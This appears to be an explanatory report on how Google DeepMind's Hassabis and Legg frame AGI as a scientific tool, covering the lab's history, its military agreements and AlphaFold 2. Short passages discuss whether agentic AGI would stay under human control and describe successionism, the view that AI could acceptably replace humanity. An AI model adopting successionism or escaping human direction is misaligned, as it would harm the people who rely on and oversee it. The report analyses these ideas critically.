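# Google DeepMind's leaders on AGI as a scientific tool for humanity

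## What Hassabis and Legg claim about AGI

Google DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded it as DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. The laboratory now uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Hassabis describes AGI as an instrument that people will use, above all for science and medicine, a description this report calls the "tool framing". Legg wants the same scientific benefits but describes an agent that can reason about right and wrong for itself and whose successors could far exceed human intelligence.

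Hassabis programmed games and took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he turned to building AI full time. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He was Google DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026 and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He wrote that the change would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, in a post that AFP quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). He also still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that the change came while Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, is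 now responsible for the day-to-day work on Gemini.

Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that he is also managing editor of the institute, a platform for essays on AGI that he directs with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. Legg helped name the field. A former colleague, Ben Goertzel, wanted to write a book about the old ambition of building thinking machines with broad abilities, and Legg suggested putting the word "general" in the title. He meant a field of study, but people online soon began to ask when AGI would arrive, treating it as a kind of object that needed a definition. Legg now thinks he perhaps should have supplied one at the time.

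### The tool framing in Hassabis's own words

Hassabis and Manyika (2024) make the claim briefly in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, a commentary published in *Fortune* that November. They wrote that progress on questions such as the nature of time and consciousness will almost certainly need new tools, and that AI could be "the ultimate tool" for speeding up discovery. They then defined AGI as a system that can perform almost any cognitive task at a human level, and said its promise is that such systems "could then be used" to understand the world and solve social problems. The argument uses the word "tool" in its first step, about AI, and then presents AGI as something people build first and use afterwards.

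Hassabis kept to that pattern at the India AI summit in 2026. According to Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation*, he called AI the ultimate tool for scientific discovery and a force multiplier for human ingenuity, but compared AGI to the arrival of fire or electricity. People use fire and electricity, but the changes they brought went well beyond giving researchers a better instrument.

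Hassabis gave his fullest statement in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The format was friendly, since both men are Google executives, but Manyika asked the right question, which was whether AI is a tool, a collaborator or something else. Hassabis said that for "the next decade or so" scientists should think of AI as a tool that crunches numbers, matches patterns and does low-level coding. He expected human experts to supply the conjectures and hypotheses, and the tools to make those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. He was unsure what would happen after that, but said the systems might become more like collaborators.

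Elsewhere in the same conversation, he says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and he gives the lack of that kind of creativity as one reason why the systems of the time were not close to AGI. The other reason he gives is inconsistency. A model that solves Olympiad problems may fail at elementary mathematics when someone rephrases the question. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would also want to see a system invent a game as elegant as Go, whereas DeepMind's AlphaGo had only found new strategies for playing it. Several such feats would make a system a candidate for AGI, but he would still require a thorough search for gaps in its abilities.

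These two parts of the conversation are hard to reconcile. In the answer about tools, people have the ideas and machines do the routine work, but a system that passed the 1910 test would have very good ideas of its own. The dates add to the difficulty, because by October 2026, in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, well within the decade in which AI is supposed to remain a tool.

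Hassabis could reasonably reply that a system could propose the hypotheses while people choose which to pursue, just as the head of a research institute can employ people cleverer than she is and still decide what the institute works on. AGI could then still be called a tool, but the word would mean a machine that can do all of the work while people remain in charge, rather than one that does the routine part. That is a claim about control, and it needs its own evidence. In *Dædalus*, Hassabis proposes studying the systems' capabilities and risks scientifically, using the results to design guardrails, and then monitoring the guardrails too. This programme is sensible, but it doesn't establish that a system with the full range of human abilities would stay under human direction.

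### How Legg talks about the same thing

In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Legg defines his lowest grade of AGI as an "artificial agent" that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He uses the word "tool" for present systems and their near successors. He expects that over the next few years AI will go from being a very useful tool to doing a real share of economically valuable work, so that a job that once took 100 software engineers might take 20 using advanced AI tools. He predicts that public discussion will then grow more serious, and that people will recognise that AI is "not some nice new tool" but something that changes the structure of the economy and society. He is impatient with specialists who see AI only as an interesting tool.

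He speaks of "machine intelligence" and stops short of calling AGI a mind, but he says AGI will mark the moment when AI belongs in some sense to a similar category to human intelligence. He treats it as an open question whether a very capable future system would be conscious, and the experts he has consulted disagree.

Like Hassabis, Legg speaks of harnessing AI, expects new medicines and scientific advances from it, and uses the phrase "golden age". When he argues that machines will surpass human cognition, he compares them to a crane and the Hubble telescope, which are both tools. The two men also sound different partly because Manyika asked about science, while Fry asked what happens to society. Still, Hassabis describes a scientist using AI as an instrument, whereas Legg describes a system that does the work itself and treats what people will then do as an unsolved problem.

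### Grades of AGI, narrow systems and general models

Legg's scale helps show which kind of AGI the scientific promise depends on. He calls a system *minimal AGI* if it can do at least the cognitive tasks people typically can. He would test for this in two stages. First, the system would attempt many tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. Then a team with full access to the system's internals would spend a month or two looking for any ordinary cognitive task it fails. If they found none, Legg would accept the system as AGI for most practical purposes.

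Legg's "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. This is close to what Hassabis simply calls AGI. *Superintelligence* is a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Legg admits that every precise definition he has tried for it has had some significant problem.

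The difference between minimal and full AGI matters for claims about science. Legg points out that a typical person does not invent the successor to quantum theory. A machine that matches a typical person therefore need not revolutionise anything, and it would fail Hassabis's 1910 test. The 2024 definition, "almost any cognitive task at a human level", could describe something near minimal AGI, whereas the *Dædalus* definition covers everything the human mind can do. Hassabis says he has always defined AGI in the more demanding way. The claims that AGI is near and that AGI will transform science may therefore refer to different grades of AGI.

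A *narrow system* is built for a single kind of problem. Legg's example is AlphaFold, which he describes as advanced, very impactful, and very narrow. A *general model*, such as Gemini, is trained to handle many kinds of task. Both terms describe the range of a system's tasks, not how well it does them. AlphaFold does one thing that no person can do unaided, while a general model may do thousands of things, some of them badly.

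### A route map and a driver

In this report, a *tool* produces an output for a person who sets the goal and decides what to do with the result, while an *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. A route map is a tool because it shows the roads, but the person holding it picks the destination and the turns, and can ignore the map. A driver is an agent because the passenger only names a destination. The driver does the rest, including making many small decisions the passenger never hears about, such as what to do about a closed bridge.

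The passenger still has some control, since she chose the destination and can ask the driver to stop. But she now depends on the driver to understand her and to stop when asked. Legg describes AI as moving in this direction, from systems that answer questions to systems that can carry out tasks, such as writing software or planning a trip to Mexico to suit someone's tastes.

Agency and generality are separate properties, though people often conflate them. Legg mentions the possibility of an algorithm that makes a fortune trading on the markets but can do nothing else, which would make it a narrow agent. A general model that only answers questions is not an agent, because any action is left to the person who reads the answer.

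Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce systems that act. The system tries actions, and training adjusts it to obtain more of a numerical reward. For example, a program in a simulated maze might get ten points for reaching the exit and lose one point for every step. It wanders at first. A run that reaches the exit in 30 steps scores minus 20, and one that takes 6 steps scores 4, so the training procedure makes the moves from the shorter run more likely next time. After thousands of runs, the program heads almost straight for the exit, though nobody showed it the route. Its behaviour follows from the scoring rule a person chose, including any behaviour that person did not foresee.

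### Successionism, and three questions for the tool framing

Hassabis and Legg both judge AGI by whether it benefits people. Hassabis told Mint that winning means helping humanity to bring AGI into the world "safely and securely for the benefit of everyone". Legg's language is more compatible with machines that outgrow us, but he told Fry that great machine capability is only good if it leads to a society in which people flourish. A laboratory leader who promises a tool for humanity is taking the opposite position to successionism, because a tool's worth lies in what it does for its user. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. A successionist could count a future as a success even if machines made the discoveries and no people were left to use them.

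However, good intentions about who should benefit do not make the framing accurate. Its accuracy depends on the particular system, and three questions cover most of what matters.

Asking who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, and who decides what happens with the result helps show whether a system stays under human direction. With AlphaFold, people do all three. The questions get harder to answer once a system plans its own steps, and harder still if it judges for itself which goals are ethical, as Legg would like it to be able to do.

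Hassabis's account of how Google DeepMind chooses scientific problems suggests that the benefits of AI in science often don't depend on general intelligence. He looks for a vast space of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the structure of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise, like the score in a game or the free energy of a physical system. Among the problems that qualify, he prefers those whose solution would open whole new branches of research. None of these conditions requires a general system, and if narrow systems can deliver the cures and the materials, their record is evidence for AI in science but not much evidence about AGI. The best argument that general intelligence is needed also comes from *Dædalus*. Hassabis expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from connections between distant fields, and a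 system limited to proteins will not find a method from economics that applies to them or generate new questions.

Among AGI's possible benefits, Hassabis puts human health first, especially treating the diseases that fall hardest on poorer parts of the world, followed by energy, climate and the environment. In the 2024 essay, Hassabis and Manyika point to free access to AlphaFold's predictions and to a flood-warning service that covers hundreds of millions of people in more than 80 countries. A company chose to give both away, and it could choose differently for its next system. Legg is more worried than Hassabis about who will benefit, at least in these conversations. He expects AGI to make the economy much larger, but he thinks people may no longer be able to exchange their labour for a share of it, and he does not claim to know what should replace that arrangement.

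## The founding mission and its history inside Google

DeepMind's founders planned to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said this was the actual business plan he took to venture capitalists in 2010. Britain had few such investors at the time, and the plan confused them, but Hassabis said "we really meant it".

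Hassabis first showed the company's name in public that August, on a slide at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 profile in the magazine *1843*. Futurists use "the singularity" to mean a point at which machines improve themselves too quickly for people to keep up. Hassabis's talk was more modest and mostly about method. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he thought the brain was too subtle for that. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which was like studying a computer's transistors to find out how Excel works. He proposed to borrow the brain's general methods of learning instead. Recent studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and he wanted software that did something similar. Such a program wouldn't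 need experts to supply the rules of each new subject, so one system might work for all of them.

Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the conference, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel had said the year before that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long, since he thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Hassabis officially founded the company on 15 November 2010.

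Legg (2014) described the plan in slightly different words. In *From academia to industry*, the abstract of a talk to computing students, he wrote that the founders wanted to create "artificial agents with general intelligence". This wording suggests that the founders always meant to build systems that act, and that calling AGI a tool described what people would do with those systems. It doesn't prove that Legg and Hassabis disagreed, because "agent" is a standard term in reinforcement learning.

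### How the wording changed

At Stanford, Hassabis explained that "solve intelligence" meant building AGI and, ideally, understanding intelligence along the way. "Everything else" meant the big questions in science, "all of them", including the nature of time and reality. There were too many for one lifetime, so he decided to build something that would help the best scientists make faster progress. He now thinks the second step is much broader than science and medicine, though he was already describing it more broadly years ago. Hodson quotes him telling the *Observer*, a British newspaper, that he expected AGI to master macroeconomics and financial systems as well as cancer, climate change, energy and genomics.

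The founders left the slogan out when they wrote for a general audience in 2015. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay for the website Edge, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) hoped that AI could contribute by "augmenting our collective capacity" to draw insight from data, and by helping people to invent technologies for "some of our toughest global challenges". This was a more modest aim than the slogan's. They added that the benefits would depend on people applying the technology with care, and that everyone should think seriously about its safety and ethics. They expected the remaining technical problems to occupy a generation of researchers, and saw an advantage in the wait because it would give the field time to work on the ethical questions. At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year, which would mean the field had about 15 years for that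 work, less than the generation the essay expected.

The slogan remained in use after the essay, and Hodson gave it as the company's mission statement in 2019. On its website in 2026, however, Google DeepMind describes a team working to build AI "safely and responsibly" and to "ensure AI benefits everyone". Its aims include transforming work and serving diverse communities as well as advancing science. The company still describes AGI there as a technology that could bring about one of the greatest transformations in history, but it does not mention the two steps.

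The 2010 version didn't mention safety or who should benefit, so the additions are improvements on paper. But they are very hard to break, because a promise to benefit everyone doesn't specify what the laboratory will refuse to build or whom it will refuse to supply. The later disputes over military work were about those two questions. Hassabis still seems fond of the original, and told the Stanford audience that the company might go back to it.

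### The case for building intelligence first

The slogan implies an argument about the order of work. Every hard problem, whether it concerns a disease or a battery, takes intelligence to solve, so a general problem solver would help with all of them. If there are enough such problems, building the solver first is more efficient than working on each problem separately, because the effort of building it is spread over all of them.

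Suppose a team faces ten problems that would each take 20 years to solve, or 200 years in all. If it first spent 20 years building a system that thinks ten times as fast as the team, each problem would then take two years, and the whole programme would take 40 years, including the time spent building the system.

DeepMind's early work on video games gave some support to the idea that one learning method could serve many purposes. A program called DQN had to learn Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. Its first game was Pong, and for months it couldn't win a single point. Hassabis was running out of money and wondered whether he had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and later whole games, and it eventually learned 49 Atari titles. DQN became very good at Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of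 blocks, but Hodson points out that it would have needed thousands more rounds of training if someone had moved the paddle slightly higher up the screen. What it learned didn't carry over even to a slightly altered version of the same game, and the plan to solve everything else requires much more generality than that.

A more serious difficulty is that most problems take more than intelligence to solve. Researchers also have to run experiments, raise money and persuade people, and thinking faster doesn't necessarily speed up any of this. Suppose thinking accounts for only half of the 20 years each problem takes in the example above. The new system cuts that half from ten years to one, but the other ten years remain, so the programme takes 130 years instead of 40. If thinking accounts for only a tenth of the time, the programme takes 202 years, and the team would have finished sooner by starting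 on the problems straight away. Even AlphaFold depended on experimental work, since it learned from about 150,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over some 50 years.

Hodson raises the problem of politics. A program that learns from a score needs someone to supply that score, and for the climate the obvious candidate is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. An oil company, however, measures its success by its share price. Reconciling the two requires satisfying many people with conflicting interests, which better calculation alone won't achieve.

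Hassabis largely agrees that politics is an obstacle, and regards this as a reason to want AI. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that he doubts people will act collectively on the climate quickly enough to make a meaningful difference. He therefore expects the solution to come from technology, such as new sources of energy, and compared AI to the cavalry. If clean energy becomes almost free, governments will no longer have to persuade anyone to pay more for it. Money is also an obstacle in medicine, where drug companies neglect diseases that mainly affect poor countries because they can't earn a return there. Hassabis hopes AI will make drug discovery so cheap that his company Isomorphic Labs could develop treatments for these diseases without needing to earn a return.

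This reply is good wherever a cheaper technology would change what people choose to do, but weaker for things that stay scarce. Perrigo objected that land is finite and that some people would still control the wealth. Hassabis answered that abundant resources would remove a major source of conflict and inequality, but accepted that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it. He also admitted he hadn't spent much time on how societies would redistribute the wealth, and that he probably should.

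Hassabis has also cast some doubt on the order of the two steps. He told the Stanford audience that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best scientists could criticise each other's ideas. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but people wouldn't have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have turned parts of the work into specialised systems such as AlphaFold along the way. If so, a good part of "everything else" depended only on ideas that came out of the attempt to solve intelligence.

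In his account, chatbots ended that possibility. He had not expected a model to learn so much from language alone, and once models could, AI became a commercial product that companies could improve by spending more. He now sees the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that takes extra time over safety gives an advantage to one that doesn't. DeepMind was by then part of Google, so its founders could not decide alone how to respond.

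### The sale to Google and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million, while the AFP report in ETV Bharat gives $650 million. Hassabis didn't need to sell, since the company had cash and he had sketched a plan to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating to get DeepMind both without losing control.

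In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that under the terms of the agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner, a safety researcher who left the laboratory in 2026, is a critic of Hassabis, but the condition doesn't seem to be in dispute. When Perrigo described it to Hassabis as part of a signed contract, Hassabis defended what had happened since and did not deny that the contract existed.

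Hodson reports that the companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put an Ethics Board in control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. According to a person familiar with the deal, this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous work. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. But the companies had not publicly named its members, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so outsiders had little way of knowing whether the board met or had ever overruled anyone.

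As Hodson describes it, the agreement covered a technology that didn't yet exist. It did not stop Google from reorganising what DeepMind had already built. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to develop Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse. Because Streams needed medical records, he appointed a panel of outsiders to review the work and promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and within a week the public learned that DeepMind Health would become part of it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice.

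DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google still couldn't use the data for its other products. One member of the review panel, Mike Bracken, had already quit, reportedly because he thought it was more for show than for oversight. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought it was unusually strong because its members had no duty of confidentiality. Both could be right, since the members were free to criticise the company but didn't have its directors' powers.

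DeepMind also needed Google's money. In 2017 it lost £282 million, spending £200 million on staff and billing other Alphabet companies only £54 million. Even if a board gave DeepMind control over its inventions, losses like these meant it would still have to keep its owner happy.

### The independence talks and the merger with Google Brain

DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure that would have given them more autonomy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks.

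Hassabis later told his biographer, in remarks quoted by Turner, that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through safeguards that would hold without anyone having to rely on the other side's goodwill. He decided to work on building "real trust" instead, and wanted a position from which he could help decide safety questions as they came up. There is a sensible case for this, since no lawyer drafting a contract in 2014 could have anticipated the race over chatbots, whereas a respected person inside the company can respond to events. However, it only works if the company keeps listening to him and he is prepared to object when it matters.

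In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI group it had started in 2011. Google Brain's researchers had invented the Transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presented the merger to employees as a way to make faster progress and to develop more capable systems more safely. Hassabis led the combined unit. He announced a Scientific Board under Kavukcuoglu to oversee the unit's research progress and direction, in a note to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023). Legg was one of the five people who would choose the board's members.

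The merger gave Hassabis authority over much more of Google's research, but it also committed his laboratory to Google's products. It probably also made the military condition harder to apply, because with both groups working on Gemini, it would be difficult to separate DeepMind's technology from the rest of Google's.

### The end of the weapons pledge

Google's own AI Principles of 2018, as Turner quotes them, ruled out both weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That year, Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and other senior employees also pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision.

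On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Perrigo reports that by April the US and Israeli militaries were among the customers for Google's services, including DeepMind's AI.

Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He argued that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become much more dangerous and it was no longer safe to assume that democratic values would win out. He regarded capable models that anyone could download and use for anything, such as DeepSeek and Llama, as a commodity. For custom work, he wanted to focus on cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought the company had a moral duty to help because it was the best in the world. He said that "nothing's changed about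 our principles", that the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

Turner answers that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, so the two statements can't both be true. Turner has the stronger argument. A rule that forbids a kind of weapon and a rule that requires someone to weigh its benefits against its harms could easily lead to opposite decisions about the same contract. Hassabis's reasons also don't justify everything Google did. They make a good case for helping governments with cyber defence and biosecurity, but the old principles, as Turner quotes them, prohibited neither.

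### The Pentagon agreement and the resignations

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use". Turner explains that this would leave the companies unable to forbid autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which damaged its business with other firms. Google signed an agreement in April. In early May the department announced agreements with Google and seven other companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The department said the agreements would speed up its transformation into "an AI-first fighting force".

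According to Free Press Journal's *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*, the contract describes Google's AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. A Google spokesperson said in May that the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian account of reporting by *Business Insider*. The same account says a classified agreement limits how far Google can oversee the use of its technology. So if the department took a different view of what oversight is appropriate, Google might not find out, and under the reported terms it couldn't stop the use if it did.

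Turner had sought something firmer in a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, including provisions for human control over AI targeting. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it on to senior policy staff. Turner says they never got back to him, while Google told *Business Insider* that it had been receptive to his ideas. About 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees signed a petition against any classified work. Turner also had lunch with Dean, whom he considered indispensable to Google, hoping Dean would threaten to resign. None of it worked, and Turner left on 9 June.

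In his account, published in July, Turner largely argues against relying on a place in the decision-making. He writes that Hassabis had one throughout, yet the final contract contained no binding concession to the employees who had raised ethical concerns. He allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but he could hardly imagine terms much weaker than those Google accepted. He concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. The government's treatment of Anthropic helps to explain why Google's leaders might have thought a refusal too damaging. But the "trustless" safeguards that Hassabis had given up on are meant for this kind of pressure.

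*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently, the kind of work the mission promises. In her resignation letter, she wrote that AI might help decarbonise grids and benefit humanity in a "fantasy world", but not in this one, and not with the general-purpose AI that companies are racing to develop.

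The military contracts are not nearly enough to support Liguori's prediction that the race to deploy AI agents will be a "net evil", but her objection to general-purpose systems is stronger. A program that routes electricity is of little use to an army, but a general model that can help a grid operator can probably help an army too, and the customer decides how to use it. AGI could therefore remain a tool under human direction, as Hassabis hopes, and people could still use it for things its makers once promised to prevent.

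### Hassabis becomes chair

Hassabis handed over the daily running of the laboratory on 5 August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* reproduces the messages he and Pichai sent to staff. Pichai wrote that they had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted to help influence what came next. He said he would also do more at Isomorphic Labs, because it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world" and he could think of no better way than helping to cure diseases such as cancer.

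Kavukcuoglu, who has worked at the laboratory for 13 years, now runs it as senior vice-president and reports to Pichai. He oversees the Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams that build the Gemini app and serve developers. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

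Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that when Hassabis changed roles, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, several top researchers had left for competitors, and multiple employees had said publicly that they resigned over the Pentagon deal. On the same day, Google announced that Dean was leaving to start a company, though a spokesperson said the two moves were not connected. These reports do not show that the military dispute led to Hassabis's change of role. He will continue to advise Pichai on AGI and Kavukcuoglu on models and research, but they now make the decisions.

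## AlphaFold as the main evidence

Hassabis already has one strong example of AI's value in AlphaFold. He and his colleague John Jumper won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and David Baker won the other half for building new proteins (Demming, 2024, *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards*). In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) went on from AlphaFold to other sciences, and near the end he called AGI "the ultimate general-purpose tool to help us understand the universe". But AlphaFold is a narrow system, so how far it supports a claim about AGI depends on how it works, what it has done for biology, and where its abilities came from.

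### Protein structures and Levinthal's paradox

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, needs a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on. Researchers can easily infer the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape takes laboratory work. In the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the pattern the X-rays make.

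Determining one protein structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a working paper by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). Researchers therefore have experimental structures for fewer than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they know. Even for human proteins, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids by 2021, after decades of effort, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021).

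In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that nobody could find a protein's shape by trying all the possibilities. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 10^47. Testing 10^13 of them every second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Hassabis prefers a much larger estimate of 10^300 shapes for a typical protein.

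Yet proteins fold within milliseconds, a puzzle known as Levinthal's paradox. The usual explanation is that a protein doesn't search at random. Parts of the chain that attract each other come together early, and each step rules out most of the remaining shapes, so the chain moves fairly directly towards a stable one. Hassabis inferred that something about the problem guides the folding, and that a program might learn it.

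Researchers can guess which parts of a protein lie close together when it folds by comparing the same protein in many species. The amino acids at two positions that touch tend to change together over millions of years. For example, if one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge, a mutation that reverses one charge may stop the protein from working unless the other reverses as well.

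The first AlphaFold, from 2018, used a neural network to turn these correlations into a map of the distances between amino acids. A separate procedure then built a shape to fit the map. The system beat its competitors, but biologists didn't consider it good enough to replace experiments.

### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2 was a completely different model, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The user supplies a sequence of amino acids. The program searches databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion proteins, for related sequences from other organisms. It lines up the matches in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, in which each row is a sequence and each column is a position in the protein. If laboratories have determined the structures of some related proteins, the program can use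 those too, although it does nearly as well without them.

The main part of the network works on this alignment and a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each entry holds what the network has inferred about the two amino acids' relative positions. Forty-eight successive blocks update both tables. If columns 12 and 85 of the alignment tend to change together, the entry for that pair can indicate that amino acids 12 and 85 are close. The pair table also affects which parts of the alignment the network weights most.

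The blocks also update pairs in groups of three, because the distances in a real object have to be consistent. If amino acid 12 is 5 ångströms from amino acid 85 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and 85 is 6 ångströms from 140, then 12 and 140 can't be more than 11 ångströms apart. Jumper and colleagues arranged the calculations so that the network could easily learn this constraint, rather than programming it in as a fixed rule.

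The next part, the structure module, converts the tables into positions in space. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and turns them in steps. They don't have to stay connected, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest of the chain. Training discourages broken links, and a conventional physics program repairs any that remain, though this doesn't make the structure measurably more accurate.

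The program then feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. They trained extra structure modules to see what shape the network had reached after each block in each of four passes. For the protein LmrP, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

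AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy at each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues checked these confidence scores on 10,795 protein chains made public after the training data cutoff, and found a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy. Biologists can therefore see which parts of a prediction to be wary of, which makes the system much more useful as a tool.

The network learned all this from examples. Training adjusted it to reduce the gap between the atomic positions it predicted and those laboratories had measured. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the laboratory structures. The main training run took about 11 days.

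### The CASP14 test

The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy is unusually good because outsiders set the test, a competition called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) that has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers obtain structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and give competitors only the proteins' sequences. Competitors can't look up the answers, and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are scoring, according to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*.

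The main score runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* defines it as the average of the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. A prediction with percentages of 60, 80, 96 and 100 scores 84. The assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020.

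Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 87 protein domains, the sections of a protein that assessors score separately. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, while the next best group's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. For every group, the measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 in CASP's overall ranking and Baker's group came second with 92.1.

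AlphaFold also did well outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 recently published protein chains that had no close relative in the training data. John Moult, who founded CASP, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved. He was right to qualify the claim, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it.

### The free database and its effect on research

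After CASP14, Jumper mentioned in a meeting that the team could predict the structures of millions of proteins in a month. "Why don't we just do that?" Hassabis replied, according to Mint. In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures in an online database with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and released the code. A year later the database held more than 200 million structures, covering almost every known protein, and anyone could download them for free.

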